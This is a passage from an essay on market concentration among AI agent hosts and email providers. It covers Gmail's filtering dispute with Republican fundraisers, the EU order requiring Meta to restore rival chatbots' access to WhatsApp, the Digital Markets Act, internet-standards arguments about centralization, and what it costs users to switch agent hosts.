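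Those reasons would apply at least as strongly to someone with a small mail server. An agent's owner might face a similar difficulty if a website turns the agent away, unless the owner also has an account there. Because the case never reached trial, it established little about how Gmail's filter works.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took up the complaint in August 2025. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, a letter to Google's parent company, Alphabet, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) cited reports that Gmail blocked Republican messages but let through similar Democratic ones. He warned that such treatment could lead to an investigation and enforcement. Ferguson relied on press reports and public comments and did not find that Google had broken the law. Google replied that its filters used objective signals and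 treated all senders alike, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

Experts who monitor spam blamed the senders. Krebs (2025) reports data from spamtraps, email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Mail that reaches them suggests that the sender bought or scraped its address list. In late July 2025, messages from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed reached one company's spamtraps nearly four times as often as those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. SURBL, a blocklist provider, had seen the same pattern. Its chief executive told Krebs that the company did not care whether the content was political.

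SURBL removed WinRed from its list on 20 August. Google confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data in Gmail, according to a New York Post story reposted by Horton (2025). emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* asks why such services would keep strict standards if a large receiver drops them when they cause political trouble.

The researchers Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimate that the filtering cost Republican campaigns 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million over two periods in 2025 (reported in Barrabi, 2026, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*). That is about $823 per donation, which seems high for a first gift made through an email, so the dollar figure should be treated with caution. In the later period, from the end of June to mid-September, first-time donations fell by 75% across Gmail,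 Outlook and Yahoo together. A shared cause, such as WinRed's sending habits or a blocklist, would explain that drop better than political intent at Google.

In August 2026 Google announced that verified political senders could bypass Gmail's spam filter from 8 September. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that senders must register with an election authority, pass identity and background checks, and keep their spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called it a "VIP lane" and suspected that Google had given in to Republican pressure. Google said it wanted to provide long-term clarity for campaigns and users.

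Whatever Google's motive, the campaigns got a way around its filter after losing in court. Carlos Fenollosa, who had followed the rules for years, had no comparable way to get his personal mail delivered. This difference in treatment supports the argument in the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* that a few companies have too much unaccountable power over mail, even if their filtering isn't politically motivated. Senders also have less information about their standing than before. *Goodbye reputation charts* (Gurley, 2025) reports that Google retired its domain and IP reputation dashboards in September 2025, though it still shows senders their spam rates and delivery errors.

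### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Unlike Google and the RNC, Meta and the AI companies that reach their users through WhatsApp are competitors. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp's business service that barred companies from using it to offer general-purpose AI assistants. Meta's own assistant remained available in the app.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025 while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee.

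A fee can exclude a rival as effectively as a ban. Suppose WhatsApp charged an assistant's maker 5 cents for each reply, and a customer received 20 replies a day. The maker would owe $30 a month, so it would lose money on a $20 subscription even before paying for the model. The same fee would not disadvantage Meta's assistant, because Meta would be paying itself.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The Straits Times reports in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) that the order was the Commission's first interim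 measure since 2019.

Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. The objection is partly reasonable, since carrying messages costs money. But free access also helps small AI companies that could not afford the fee, and the Commission feared these companies might leave the market before it finished investigating.

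Meta also argued that "technical pressures" justified the exclusion, but the Commission rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Anthropic made a similar argument about capacity when it stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions. Such a claim is easier to believe if the company applies the same limits to its own product.

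The order is temporary and does not settle whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until June 2029 or until the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. It covers companies that offer assistants through WhatsApp's business service, so someone who connects OpenClaw to a personal WhatsApp account may gain nothing from it.

### The EU's rules for large platforms

The Commission acted on WhatsApp under ordinary competition law. The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The act applies to listed types of service, including search engines, app stores and virtual assistants.

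An agent such as Muse seems to fit the act's definition of a virtual assistant, which covers software that handles requests and gives access to other services. But the rules apply only after the Commission designates the particular service, and it designated no virtual assistants when it named the first gatekeepers in 2023. The usual test includes having 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, sustained over three years. Muse and dots launched in September 2026, so neither can have met it. The Commission can designate a service earlier if an investigation shows that the service will soon have an entrenched position.

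Designation would matter most to people who want to leave a host. A gatekeeper must give users free, continuous access to the data they provided or generated by using the service. Meta is already a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but that does not bring Muse under the same rules. The act requires WhatsApp to work with other services only for messaging between people, which is one reason the Commission had to use competition law to help rival assistants.

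### Why open standards are not enough

An open standard for agents may not be enough to prevent such disputes. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but cannot prevent it alone. The RFC series includes the IETF's standards, but this document gives one engineer's view and is not a standard.

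One of its examples is email, where spam defences pushed people towards specialists. The chat protocol XMPP had a different problem. It let people on different services talk to one another, but many of the largest services chose not to connect. A shop could likewise adopt the Personal Agent Protocol in full and still accept agents from only three companies.

Nottingham finds several popular remedies weak. A blockchain can spread a system's operation over many computers while a few people still control its software or rules. Standards bodies could refuse to publish any protocol that permits centralization, but that rule would exclude almost every existing internet protocol. A governing body with members from all sides can work for a narrow function, such as managing domain names, but it is hard to set up and the companies it oversees may capture it. A neutral directory of agents would face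 the same risk of capture.

Other remedies look more promising. Standards bodies can write open specifications for functions that companies now control, especially where the law requires those companies to work with others, and can make it easier to switch providers. An intermediary should enter a conversation only if one of the two sides has asked for it, and should see only what its job requires. A remote browser meets the first condition because the agent's owner chose it, but does badly on the second because it can read the owner's passwords. A service that only checks signatures needs to see much less.

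Even a successful remedy may shift centralization to another part of the system. Nottingham warns in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that centralization "has a habit of popping up elsewhere". Under PACT, for example, it could reappear among the shared moderators.

### What it costs to leave

Someone who owns a domain can change mail hosts by editing its MX record and keep the same address. The owner also has to copy old messages and update the authentication records, but standard tools exist for both. A person with a gmail.com address cannot take it to another company, because Google owns the domain.

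Leaving a hosted agent involves more.

| What has to move | Mail on the owner's domain | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Copy the messages with standard tools | Download whatever history the host provides |
| What it has learned | Rebuild a few filters | Copy its notes, if the host reveals them |
| Access to other accounts | Little or none | Approve the new agent at each service |
| Standing with receivers | The domain keeps its record | The old host keeps its reputation |

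Chat assistants already let users export some of their data. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic lets people copy out what Claude remembers about them or import memories from another assistant as text. Such notes should be easier to move than most software data, because any capable model can read them. A new agent would not need a special file format to understand a note that its owner prefers aisle seats or never buys refilled ink.

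But neither kind of export transfers the access that an agent such as Muse or dots needs to do its work. When someone connects an agent to a calendar, the calendar service usually gives permission to that agent's host. For safety, it should not accept the same permission from another company. A person with 15 connected services may therefore have to repeat 15 approvals when switching hosts. A separate password manager reduces the work for ordinary logins, so Muse would be somewhat easier to leave if Meta carries out its plan to support 1Password.

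European data protection law also helps only in part. People can request a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, which regulators interpret to include records of their use of a service. The right generally excludes a company's own inferences, so an agent's guess that its owner is about to change jobs might stay with the old host.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files on a machine the user controls, and its October release added full backups. Moving to another computer is therefore fairly simple, though moving to a different harness takes more work. A self-hoster can also change model suppliers without moving the memory or repeating approvals.

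The effort of switching hosts limits how much a rival's lower price can attract customers. If moving takes three hours and the user values that time at £15 an hour, the old host can charge up to £3.75 a month more than its rival before a move would pay for itself within a year. This gap could grow as the agent accumulates memories and permissions.

### The case that prices will stay low

Concentration does not always lead to high prices. If two or three large hosts have similar costs and compete for the same customers, one that raises its price may lose many of them. In the audit example, a second host with a million users could undercut the first and remove most of the £60 margin. Nottingham notes that large operators can pass on savings from their size, and a concentrated market does not always have a competition problem. Meta already offers Muse free for most uses, although a launch price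 may not last.

Open-weight models and free harnesses give users another way to leave a large host. A small managed host can combine OpenClaw with a cheap open-weight model without building either. This service can restrain prices even if most people never choose it, because they could switch to it if a large host became too expensive. This is the strongest reason to think that users could do well in a market where hardly anyone self-hosts.

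A company that charges users little could still treat businesses badly. If Muse's users leave their shopping to it, a shop that wants their orders has to accept Meta's terms, even when rival agents offer better ones. Meta could charge the shop for each order and still give Muse away. Users who compared results from two agents would weaken Meta's position, but many might not bother. Gmail is also free for personal users, but there have still been disputes over whose mail its filter lets through.

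Small hosts' ability to hold down large hosts' prices also depends on whether other services admit their agents. If OpenClaw costs £5 a month to run, a large host will struggle to charge £30 for the same work. But if banks and shops admit only agents from recognised hosts, OpenClaw can no longer do much of that work, and its low price will matter much less.
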